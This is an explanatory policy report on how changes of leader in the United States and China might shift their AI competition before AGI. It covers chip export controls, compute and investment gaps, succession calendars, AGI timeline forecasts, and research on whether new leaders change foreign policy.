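# How changes of leader in the United States and China could alter AI competition before AGI

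## What are the two countries competing over, and who decides?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of wealth and military strength. Their companies compete to train the most capable models. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing restricts American access to rare earths, both of which the industry needs. Many American developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The leaders of the two countries may change before anyone builds it. Donald Trump's term as US president ends in January 2029. The Chinese Communist Party, which Xi Jinping has led since 2012, is due to renew its leadership at its five-yearly congress in autumn 2027. How much a successor could change depends on what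 the countries are competing over and who else has a say.

### AGI and the case for getting there first

Definitions of AGI vary but overlap. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND, mostly describes a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range of work, with some autonomy. Froman, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, adds in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* (October 2025) that the system improves itself. Since September 2026 the US administration has called all AI, including chatbots, "Super Intelligence", so its term doesn't distinguish AGI from other AI. The executive order behind the change left the legal definition of AI as it was, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter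 (November 2026).

The case for a lasting first-mover advantage depends on Froman's extra condition. AI already writes code and runs experiments for the people who build the next AI, so a company with a better model does research faster and gets its next model sooner. If this feedback loop is strong enough, followers also improve more slowly, and a lead of a few months grows. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (Qi Ruifeng, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), sees early signs of this. He cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. Qi acknowledges that nobody has yet shown a permanent difference in speed between the two countries.

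A country that leads in AI would still have to turn that lead into power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and knock-on political effects. The last two could easily hurt the country that got there first. None of the five is automatic, since a state would have to apply AGI to particular tasks at a tolerable cost.

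In the most alarming version of the argument, a country with AGI might find a way to destroy or block its rival's nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, doubts this. The attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements, computers cut off from any network and other ways of delivering a warhead. Froman raises a simpler doubt, asking what exactly the winner would do with its lead if the two countries reached AGI six months apart.

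These are good objections, but they don't settle how governments will behave. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. Who holds office could matter partly because a president or general secretary who thinks a short lead is decisive has a reason to spend, restrict and hurry, even if Fearon is right.

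### The inputs

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI. The United States has a very large advantage in it. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which made up about a third of China's total compute by Epoch AI's median estimate.

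Export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad, explain much of the shortage. The American controls cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China's main substitute is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the share could be around 1% by 2028. AI processors need very fast memory beside them, and Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of it as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a total lead of about a hundred to one. Chinese developers can still do a good deal with what they have. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

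The gap in capital looks almost as wide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, according to MeriTalk (2026). The Chinese figure was $12.4 billion, but CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* (2026) warns that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. The revenue gap is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

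Energy and talent favour China more. Data centers need a great deal of electricity, and JPMorganChase says in a May 2026 report that China has an edge in power supply and in the depth of its engineering workforce. The United States has long made up for having fewer engineers by attracting them from abroad, but the Stanford survey finds that it has become less able to do so.

Data is the hardest input to count. Qi argues that the most valuable training material is now the record of a strong model working through a long task, including its mistakes and corrections. A developer can collect such records from a competitor's model and train on them, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to about 24,000 accounts linked to three Chinese developers. The companies have not publicly confirmed all the details,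 and American firms have since made distillation harder. China also has rich sources of its own data in video and manufacturing. Its factories run about 2 million industrial robots, and Froman notes that they installed about 295,000 in 2024, compared with 34,000 in American factories.

### Where the two countries stand at the end of 2026

The United States is ahead in models, compute and private capital. China is ahead in electricity and industrial robots, and it has many more companies able to build a competitive model. Qi reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth with 47. The American lead among publicly released models is probably six to nine months. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. *Two Loops*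 (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how cheap, open models attract users whose adaptations then contribute to further development.

The estimate of six to nine months needs some justification, because published measurements of the gap differ widely. Besides the Stanford survey, the main measurements come from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, and from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

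| Source | Period | Chinese models compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | From 2023 to about the start of 2026 | Best at each date | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| MeriTalk, on the Stanford survey | March 2026 | Best available | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Qi, on Artificial Analysis | Late 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 points (65 to 47) |

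Much of the disagreement comes from easy tests. When both countries' models get nearly everything right, the gap between their scores is a poor guide to how they compare on harder work. On one set of school competition mathematics, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 99.5%, but on an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, the scores were 41.7% and 80.1%.

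The same thing happened with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. After it beat the strongest American models in one ranking of front-end coding, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers then found it well below the newest leading models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) still reported a difference of about 3%. Later that month, Artificial Analysis added harder and unpublished tasks to its index, and a Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world dropped out of the top ten. The harder tests are the better guide to a competition over AGI. There is little evidence of how many months Chinese models lagged in late 2026, though Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are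 under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine.

### Who decides in Washington

The president directs the executive branch and can set its priorities without anyone's approval. In his AI Action Plan, for instance, Trump told CAISI to test Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI is in the Commerce Department because that department also writes the export controls and grants licences under a law that Congress passed in 2018.

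A single licensing decision can give China as much computing power as years of its own chip production. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Congress controls federal spending and can write a president's policy into law or forbid it. Its members can also put pressure on the administration without passing a law. Before Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing, the Democratic senator Chris Coons argued against letting China have Nvidia's best chips, and the Republican Jim Banks wrote to the administration about the security risks, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

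US state governments matter because Congress has been slow to act. California and New York have laws that require safety reports from leading AI developers, and in May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a similar bill in Illinois. An OpenAI executive told reporters that enough large states passing similar laws would amount to a national standard.

Companies own nearly everything that the policy is about. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. AI companies also choose what to build and when to release it, and their allies spend millions on election campaigns.

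### Who decides in Beijing

In China, the Communist Party directs the state. The general secretary, Xi Jinping, chairs the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body. He also heads the armed forces and the state. Xi sets broad direction more than detail. In April 2025, for example, he used a Politburo study session to call for self-reliance in AI, including in advanced chips and basic software. The Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, coordinates technology policy across the bureaucracy.

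The State Council, China's cabinet, turns policy direction into plans. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Below it, the National Development and Reform Commission steers investment, the industry ministry promotes AI in factories, and the commerce ministry runs China's export controls. The Cyberspace Administration, which also answers to the Party, regulates what AI services may offer the public.

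Local governments provide land, subsidies and test sites. Wuhan, for example, has tried out "city brain" systems that link traffic cameras and other sensors with autonomous vehicles. The firms are more independent than this chain of command suggests. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. With so many companies, a Chinese leader could not steer the whole industry through any one of them.

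Chinese policy is not yet organised around AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but still ranks lower there than in Silicon Valley. Because Beijing has not decided how much priority to give AGI, a general secretary who cared more or less about it would have room to change course.

### What a leader can change, and with whose help

The rest of the story turns on three areas of policy: investment, regulation and cooperation.

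An American president supports AI investment mostly by removing obstacles to private spending. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered faster permits for data centers. New subsidies need approval from Congress, and data centers need investors who expect a profit. A Chinese leader has more public money to direct. In March 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission announced a state-backed venture fund meant to draw in about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. The fund still depends on officials and fund managers to pick good companies, and money alone cannot buy chips that foreign governments block from sale to China.

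In the United States, the executive can write some rules under its existing powers, but others need new law. A president can have the Commerce Department tighten or loosen controls on chip exports within weeks. The Trump administration also wants a single federal AI standard to replace differing state laws, but a durable one needs Congress. In China the legislature rarely obstructs the leadership, and agencies can act quickly. The Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued rules for public generative AI services in July 2023, only months after publishing a draft. In October 2025 the commerce ministry claimed control over foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths. Enforcing rules across many ministries, provinces and firms is harder for Beijing than issuing them.

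Cooperation is the easiest thing for leaders to start on their own. At their May 2026 meeting in Beijing, Trump and Xi discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety, and that only the American lead made this possible. China has also pursued cooperation through institutions of its own design, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Neither leader needs a vote to open talks or make a political promise. But a formal American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and companies in both countries would have to carry out any agreement on how to train or test AI.

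## How likely is a change of leader before AGI?

Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, so the United States will have a new president before AGI unless AGI arrives in about the next two years. Xi's rule has no fixed end date, and he will probably still be in power in 2030. The timing of AGI is the least certain part of this comparison, since serious forecasts range from 2027 to about 2050.

### The American calendar

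A third Trump term is a remote possibility. The Twenty-second Amendment, ratified in 1951, bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and Trump won in 2016 and 2024. GPO's official commentary, *Twenty-Second Amendment* (2022), notes that the text bars only election. Congress passed over a broader draft that would also have stopped a two-term president from serving again, so a two-term president might still become vice president and then succeed to the presidency. The Twelfth Amendment may close that route, because it bars anyone ineligible to be president from being vice president, but lawyers disagree about whether "ineligible" covers this case. Repealing the limit would require the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

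An early departure is much more likely. Trump is 80 and will be 82 when his term ends. In recent American life tables, a man of 80 has roughly a 6% chance of dying within a year, or about one in eight over the two years left. Better medical care lowers a president's risk of death, but he could also resign, become disabled or be removed through impeachment, so one in eight is a reasonable rough estimate of the chance that Trump leaves office early.

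If Trump left early, Vice President JD Vance would become president. Next in line are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the Cabinet, starting with the secretary of state. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets had a great election night*), so they should hold the second and third places in the line from January 2027. But the presidency could change party before 2029 only if the presidency and vice presidency fell vacant at about the same time.

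The date of an early succession would affect how long the successor could stay in office. Under the Twenty-second Amendment, a successor who serves more than two years of another president's term can be elected only once. A vice president who took over before January 20, 2027 would face that limit, but one who took over after that date could be elected twice and govern until January 2037.

### The Chinese calendar

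The Communist Party is due to hold its 21st Party Congress in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74, and its 22nd in 2032, when he will be 79. The Diplomat's *China’s Political Calendar as a Guide to Leadership Succession* (2025) also points to 2035, Xi's deadline for "socialist modernization", as a reason to think he plans to stay until then. He would be 82 that year, the age at which Mao Zedong died.

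No rule requires Xi to step down. The post of general secretary has no term limit, and the state presidency, a largely ceremonial office he also holds, has had none since he changed the constitution in 2018. By custom, leaders aged 68 or over retired from the Politburo, but Xi stayed on at 69 in 2022, as Asia Society's *Xi Jinping’s Succession Dilemma* recounts.

Most observers expect Xi to serve a fourth term. Wu (2025), in *The Dictator’s Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, calls a forced resignation highly unlikely because he sees no serious challenge to Xi's leadership. Daily Pioneer's *CCP begins key meeting setting stage for Xi’s fourth term* (2026) reported that the Party's Central Committee meeting in October 2026 was meant to prepare for a fourth term. Al Majalla's *Xi Jinping and China’s deferred succession question* (2026) suggests that the succession will probably stay off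 the formal agenda until 2032 unless Xi promotes a much younger official next year.

Xi could still leave office through voluntary resignation, a revolt by other senior leaders, a military coup or sudden illness, according to Asia Society. It thinks resignation is unlikely any time soon, since even naming an heir would give other officials a second person to please. It also cites research by the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that insiders brought down two-thirds of the authoritarian rulers who were deposed. This finding is a reason to watch the people around Xi, but it doesn't give a yearly chance of his fall because it covers only rulers who were deposed.

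Xi might also give up the title of general secretary but keep power. Deng Xiaoping had the final say in Chinese politics while others held that title, and Al Majalla raises the possibility that Xi could do the same or create a new office above the existing ones. China would then have a new general secretary, but its AI policy might not change at all.

A leader's sudden death would cause more confusion over succession in China than in the United States. The Party charter has the Central Committee elect the general secretary from among the members of the Politburo Standing Committee. But the Politburo convenes the Central Committee, and the general secretary convenes the Politburo, so it is unclear who may call the meeting to fill the post when it is empty. Only the state presidency passes on automatically, to the vice president.

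### When AGI might arrive

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

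Their biggest single piece of evidence is the METR estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues work out from this that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then tried several ways of projecting forward:

- A straight-line projection of AI's improving research judgement gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027.
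- A projection from how much extra work staff think AI lets them do gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

These methods agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same evidence, which comes from one company over a short period. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. It also says it published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

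Forecasts from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, are at the other end of the range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median is 2047.

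The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, falls between the two. In autumn 2026 it was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people have answered the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised?* To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, it also needs robotic skills and high scores on tests of knowledge and programming.

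Definitions explain some of the two-decade gap between these dates. One hard-to-automate occupation, high running costs, or disagreement among the panelists could keep the panel's definition of AGI from being met for years. An AI could automate research long before it met those conditions. But an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would meet most of them, and the AI Futures Project thinks even that could arrive before 2028.

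The deeper disagreement is probably about how much automating AI research would speed up further progress. If automated researchers quickly remove the remaining obstacles, going from automating research to automating other office work takes months. If progress also has to wait for chips, experiments, workplace data and government approval, it could take much longer. Unlike the panel's dates, the AI Futures Project's headline dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

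The panel would probably give earlier dates now. It answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, half a year before METR's report on Anthropic. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR reported a model that already managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. On Metaculus, the median answer to the question Barnett set in 2020 was still October 2033 in October 2025, and it moved about three years earlier over the following year.

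The shorter forecasts have been unstable too. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the speed-up that the group inferred in November had less than a 4% chance under even its most aggressive model. A central date of 2050 now looks too late. The case for 2027 is serious, but the group has just moved its dates a long way because of one report and could easily move them again.

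For the United States, drawing a straight line between the Metaculus dates gives roughly a one-in-three chance that AGI arrives before Trump's term ends, and so a two-in-three chance that a new president takes office first. The panel's answers imply that a new president first is much more likely still, since they give AGI only about a 20% chance even by 2039 (25% of 80%). On the AI Futures Project's dates, Trump will more likely than not still be president when AGI arrives, because the group's 35–65% covers only the time before 2028 and his term runs for more than a year after that.

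### Three dates for AGI

Suppose instead that AGI arrives at the end of 2027, 2030 or 2035, which is one, four or nine years after the end of 2026. Let *h* be the chance that Xi leaves office in any given year. If *h* stays the same, the chance that he remains in office for *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, so the chance that he has left by then is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. If *h* is 4%, the chance that he has left by the end of 2030 is 1 − 0.96^4, or about 15%.

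| AGI at the end of | Presidential inaugurations passed | Party Congresses passed | Xi's age | Xi has left, *h* = 4% | Xi has left, *h* = 8% | Xi has died, risk rising with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 1 | 74 | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 77 | 15% | 28% | 13% |
| 2035 | 2 | 2 | 82 | 31% | 53% | 33% |

Both values of *h* are assumptions. American life tables give a man of 73 roughly a 3% chance of dying within a year, so 4% leaves about one percentage point for all other ways of leaving office, and 8% leaves about five. These tables are an imperfect guide for a Chinese leader with a private medical service, and Xi's risk of death may be lower.

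A constant *h* also understates the risk at older ages, because older men's yearly risk of death rises by about 9% with each year of age. A 3% risk at 73 becomes 6% at 81. The last column of the table uses this rising risk and ignores politics. It reaches 33% by the end of 2035, compared with 24% for a constant 3%. The 4% column is therefore too low for 2035, unless Xi is healthier than average.

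A planned handover in China would most likely happen at a Party Congress, so the chance of one is concentrated in 2027 and 2032, when congresses are due.

Crowd forecasts mostly point to the upper half of the range. In 2024 or earlier, 213 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will Xi Jinping continue leading China in 2030?* gave a 62.8% chance that he would. Over six years, that implies about a 7.5% chance each year that he stops leading. On Metaculus' *When will Xi Jinping leave power in China?*, 70 forecasters gave a median of July 2030, but they put a quarter of the probability before late May 2026, and Xi was still in charge after that date. Removing that quarter moves the median to about the middle of 2032, close to the 22nd Congress.

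In early December 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket put Xi's chance of remaining general secretary at just under 85% (Feng, 2026, *Polymarket purge*). That implies a chance of just over 15% that he leaves, about twice the 8% assumed for the coming year. According to an analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, such markets have some value for studying Chinese politics because traders stake money on their beliefs. But this market deserves little weight, because it had opened less than two weeks earlier and the odds on Premier Li Qiang more than doubled within a day after an anonymous account on X claimed that he would replace Xi.

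The table also shows which leaders are likely to be in office together at each date. Trump and Xi have a nearly 90% chance of both being in office at the end of 2027. At the end of 2030, the United States will almost certainly have a different president, while Xi has a 72–85% chance of still being in office. By the end of 2035, Xi's chance is close to 50%, and the United States will have had at least one new president and perhaps two, depending on whether the winner in 2028 wins again in 2032.

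China can therefore plan for a change of American leader much more easily than the United States can plan for a change of Chinese leader. Chinese officials know when Trump is due to leave, so they can decide to wait him out or to hurry a deal before he goes. They can also study his possible successors during a long campaign. American officials have no comparable date for Xi. He could govern through three more American elections, or die next month and be succeeded by someone they had hardly considered.

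### Decisions made before AGI

Who holds office when AGI arrives may matter less than who held it a few years earlier, because data centers, power stations and chip factories take years to build and researchers take years to train. People's Daily Online's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) describes China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, as "off to a good start". If AGI arrived in 2030, China would reach it under a plan adopted while Xi was in charge, even if he had since left office.

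If the most important inputs take three years to have their full effect, AGI at the end of 2027 would depend largely on choices made by the end of 2024, before Trump returned to office. Those choices include the Biden administration's controls on chip exports. AGI at the end of 2030 would depend on choices made by the end of 2027, when Trump and Xi will very probably both be in power. The president elected in 2028 would have had a full term to shape the inputs only if AGI came as late as 2035. Three years is a guess, and the delay is surely shorter for software than for power stations. But if the delay is about that long, a new leader would have to take office well before AGI to change much about who builds it.

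Other choices can't be made in advance. If an AI company reports that its models can now do its research without people, a president may have days to decide whether to demand a pause, take control of the project or call Beijing. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and on their timeline that choice would fall to Trump and Xi in 2027. On a later timeline, it could fall to new leaders who inherit most of what they have to work with. A president who took office in January 2029 could rewrite the chip rules within weeks, but could not take back the chips China had already bought or the model weights companies had already published.

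## Do new leaders change foreign policy?

On average, foreign policy changes more when a new leader depends on different supporters from the last one, and in most areas the difference is larger in autocracies than in democracies. It is hard to tell how much of the change the leader caused. Olaf Scholz became chancellor of Germany in December 2021, and within three months his government had decided to send weapons to Ukraine, which Germany had not done before. Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, attributes the decision to Russia's invasion and notes that Scholz had changed little before it. If we only compared German policy before and after he took office, the change would appear to be due to him.

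The comparison is even more misleading when the same circumstances cause both the change of leader and the change of policy. Voters often throw out governments during recessions, and coups are more common when growth is slow. In either case, any successor might have adopted much the same policies. To find the leader effect, the part of a policy change that comes from who the leader is, researchers look for leaders who left office by chance.

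### Deaths and near misses

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and 57 of the deaths had usable data on economic growth. For each of those 57, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death.

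They didn't test whether growth went up or down, because the death of a good leader should lower it and the death of a bad one should raise it. They tested whether growth moved more than usual. Let σ² be the ordinary yearly variance of growth and *T* the number of years in each average. Let θ be the effect on growth of a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality, and ρ the correlation in quality between one leader and the next. The variance of the change in growth across a death is then

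2σ²/*T* + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

The σ² term is ordinary fluctuation. The θ² term appears only if leaders matter and the successor differs from the predecessor. Jones and Olken found that the variance was 31% higher than ordinary fluctuation would produce. If successive leaders are unrelated (ρ = 0), this means a leader one standard deviation better adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

The effect came from autocracies. The estimate was 2.1 points for the deaths of 29 autocrats, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocracies, the effect was strong in those without political parties (nine deaths) and undetectable in those with them (15 deaths). That would suggest a small effect in China, where the Communist Party is pervasive. But 15 deaths is a tiny sample, and one of the study's most striking cases is China itself, where growth averaged 1.7% a year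 under Mao and 5.9% after he died.

Evidence about growth does not show whether new leaders change foreign policy. Jones and Olken also looked for unusual changes in armed conflict after leaders' deaths and found none, but wars are rare enough that the test could have missed a real effect.

Jones and Olken's later paper, *Hit or Miss* (2007), is more useful on war. Assassins tend to strike in troubled times, but once the bomb has exploded or the gun has fired, it is largely luck whether the leader dies. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall early because of bad weather and missed a bomb by 13 minutes. Jones and Olken therefore compared successful attempts with failed ones. They found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded, and based their main results on the 251 in which the attacker used the weapon.

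When an assassination attempt killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year than when the autocrat survived. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect on institutions. A leader's death made small conflicts 33 percentage points more likely to intensify and intense wars 25 points less likely to continue, though both estimates are only borderline significant. Leaders' deaths had no effect on whether a new war began, which is the result that matters most for two countries at peace.

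### The same supporters or different ones

When a leader dies in office, a colleague usually takes over. Harry Truman, for example, came from the same party as Franklin Roosevelt and inherited most of his supporters. An election can replace the party as well as the person, so studies of leaders' deaths may understate how much new leaders change foreign policy in democracies.

Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, distinguished a change of leader from a change in the groups that support the leader. A leader who relies on the same groups as the last one has reason to keep serving their interests, while one who relies on other groups, such as farmers instead of factory owners, has reason to change policy. The researchers measured how each country's votes in the UN General Assembly shifted over time. These votes are a rather low-stakes form of foreign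 policy, but nearly every country casts them and the executive usually controls them. Votes shifted more after a change of supporters, mainly in countries that weren't democracies.

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, looked at a century of alliances, sanctions and trade as well as UN votes. They again found that new leaders with different supporters bring new policies, and that democracies are at least as consistent as other countries. They give two reasons for this consistency. A democratic leader needs the support of roughly half the voters, so successive leaders' supporters overlap considerably, whereas one small ruling clique can replace another with no overlap. Democratic leaders also face legislatures, courts and officials who can obstruct them. In Trump's first term, for example, Congress would not let him remove sanctions on Russia.

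Trade was the exception, since democracies also changed course there when a leader with different supporters took office. Mattes describes trade as an issue with obvious winners and losers. American controls on AI chips look similar, because chip designers lose sales while some of their American customers gain from having less competition for supply. The president can also change the controls without a vote. These are reasons not to expect chip policy to be as stable as an alliance. Trade policy may be even less stable in autocracies. Rosendorff and Smith (2017), in *Domestic Political Determinants of the Onset of WTO Disputes*, found that changes of leader lead to trade disputes in both kinds of country but more so in autocracies, where a new leader may draw support from industries that the old one did not protect.

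The weakness of these studies is that supporters don't change at random. Voters may choose another party because the world has become more dangerous, and the danger might have changed policy anyway. Some work since 2020 deals with this. DiLorenzo and Rooney (2020), in *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency in the United Nations*, tested whether outside pressure outweighs the effect of a new leader. For UN votes, at least, the effect persists across a wide range of international conditions, according to Old Dominion University.

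Close elections make it easier to isolate the effect of a change of government, because luck helps decide who wins them. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2024) compares narrow defeats of the governing party or candidate with narrow victories, using a sample of 2,488 national elections from 1946 to 2018. A defeat improved an index of economic performance by 0.27 standard deviations over a typical four-year term, with some of the largest effects on trade. The sample includes some countries that are barely democratic, so the result doesn't contradict Jones and Olken outright. But it suggests that voting out a government has a larger effect than losing one member of it.

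Other recent work gives less support to the idea that leaders matter. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, expected changes of leader to affect which countries order arms from each other, but found no support for this using a variety of methods. *Leader Similarity and International Sanctions*, from April 2026, still describes the statistical evidence that leaders matter in international politics as "comparatively scarce".

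### The turnover trap

A new leader can make a crisis more dangerous without changing any policy. Wolford (2007) explains this in *The Turnover Trap* with a model of two states bargaining in a crisis. A state's successive leaders may differ in resolve, their willingness to fight rather than give way. Only the leaders know their own resolve, and their chances of staying in office depend partly on how the crisis goes.

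A simple example shows why uncertainty about a new president's resolve is dangerous. Suppose a rival government gains 10 if the president gives way to a demand and loses 20 if the president fights. If *p* is the chance that the president will fight, the rival gains on average from making the demand when 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 20*p*, or when *p* is below one-third. If the rival puts *p* at 25%, it makes the demand, and one time in four it gets a fight that neither side wanted. If it had known the president's resolve, it would have pressed only a president who was going to give way, and there would have been no fight.

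A new president knows that giving way once would invite more demands for the rest of the term, so even one who doesn't want to fight has reason to act tough. The rival knows this toughness may be a bluff, which gives it a reason to push harder. The danger of conflict declines over the years as each side learns what the other will do.

The trap arises only when rivals are unsure about a new leader and expect the leader to last. They gain little from testing, or building a reputation with, someone who will be gone in six months. *Same as the Old Boss* (2021), by Cathy Xuanxuan Wu, Amanda Licht and Wolford, uses this to predict which successions are dangerous. A democratic leader from a new party is unfamiliar and has a secure term. An autocrat who inherits the old regime is also fairly secure, and may turn out to be very different from the person who chose him. In a sample of rival states from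 1918 to 2007, disputes were more likely to escalate early in a leader's tenure than later, but only under these two kinds of leader. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* gives the threats that Trump and Kim Jong Un exchanged in 2017 as an example involving one leader of each kind.

The prospect of a new leader can also reduce the risk of war. Deterring a rival costs money every year, so fighting now can look cheaper than paying indefinitely. PoliSciData's *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace* explains that waiting becomes more attractive if the rival may soon have a leader who needs less deterring. By this argument, the last two years of an American president's term could be safer than the first two years of the next.

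Rivals can also study a new leader's past. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis examined the biographies of more than 2,000 leaders. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start military disputes, as were former rebels. Vance served in Iraq as a military journalist and has said he saw no real fighting, and Xi began his career as a uniformed secretary in the office that runs China's armed forces. Both therefore seem to belong in the riskier group, but this is reason for only slight concern, because the findings are averages over very different countries and people who join an army may differ from others to begin with.

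### Four possible successions

Research on leaders' supporters predicts how much policy will change, and research on the turnover trap predicts when a crisis is most likely to escalate. Applying both to four possible successors leads to quite different warnings.

| New leader | Supporters | Likely change in policy | Danger of an early crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | Mostly Trump's | Small | Lower |
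| A Democratic president | Another party's | Moderate, larger on trade and chips | Higher |
| A successor chosen by Xi | Mostly Xi's | Small at first | Higher |
| Someone who takes power against Xi's allies | Another faction's | Largest | Lower at first |

Vance would surprise Beijing the least of the four, whether he took over early or won in 2028. He could still differ from the average. Some Republicans accept policies from Trump that they might not accept from anyone else, including sales of advanced chips to China, and Vance might have to pay more attention to their objections.

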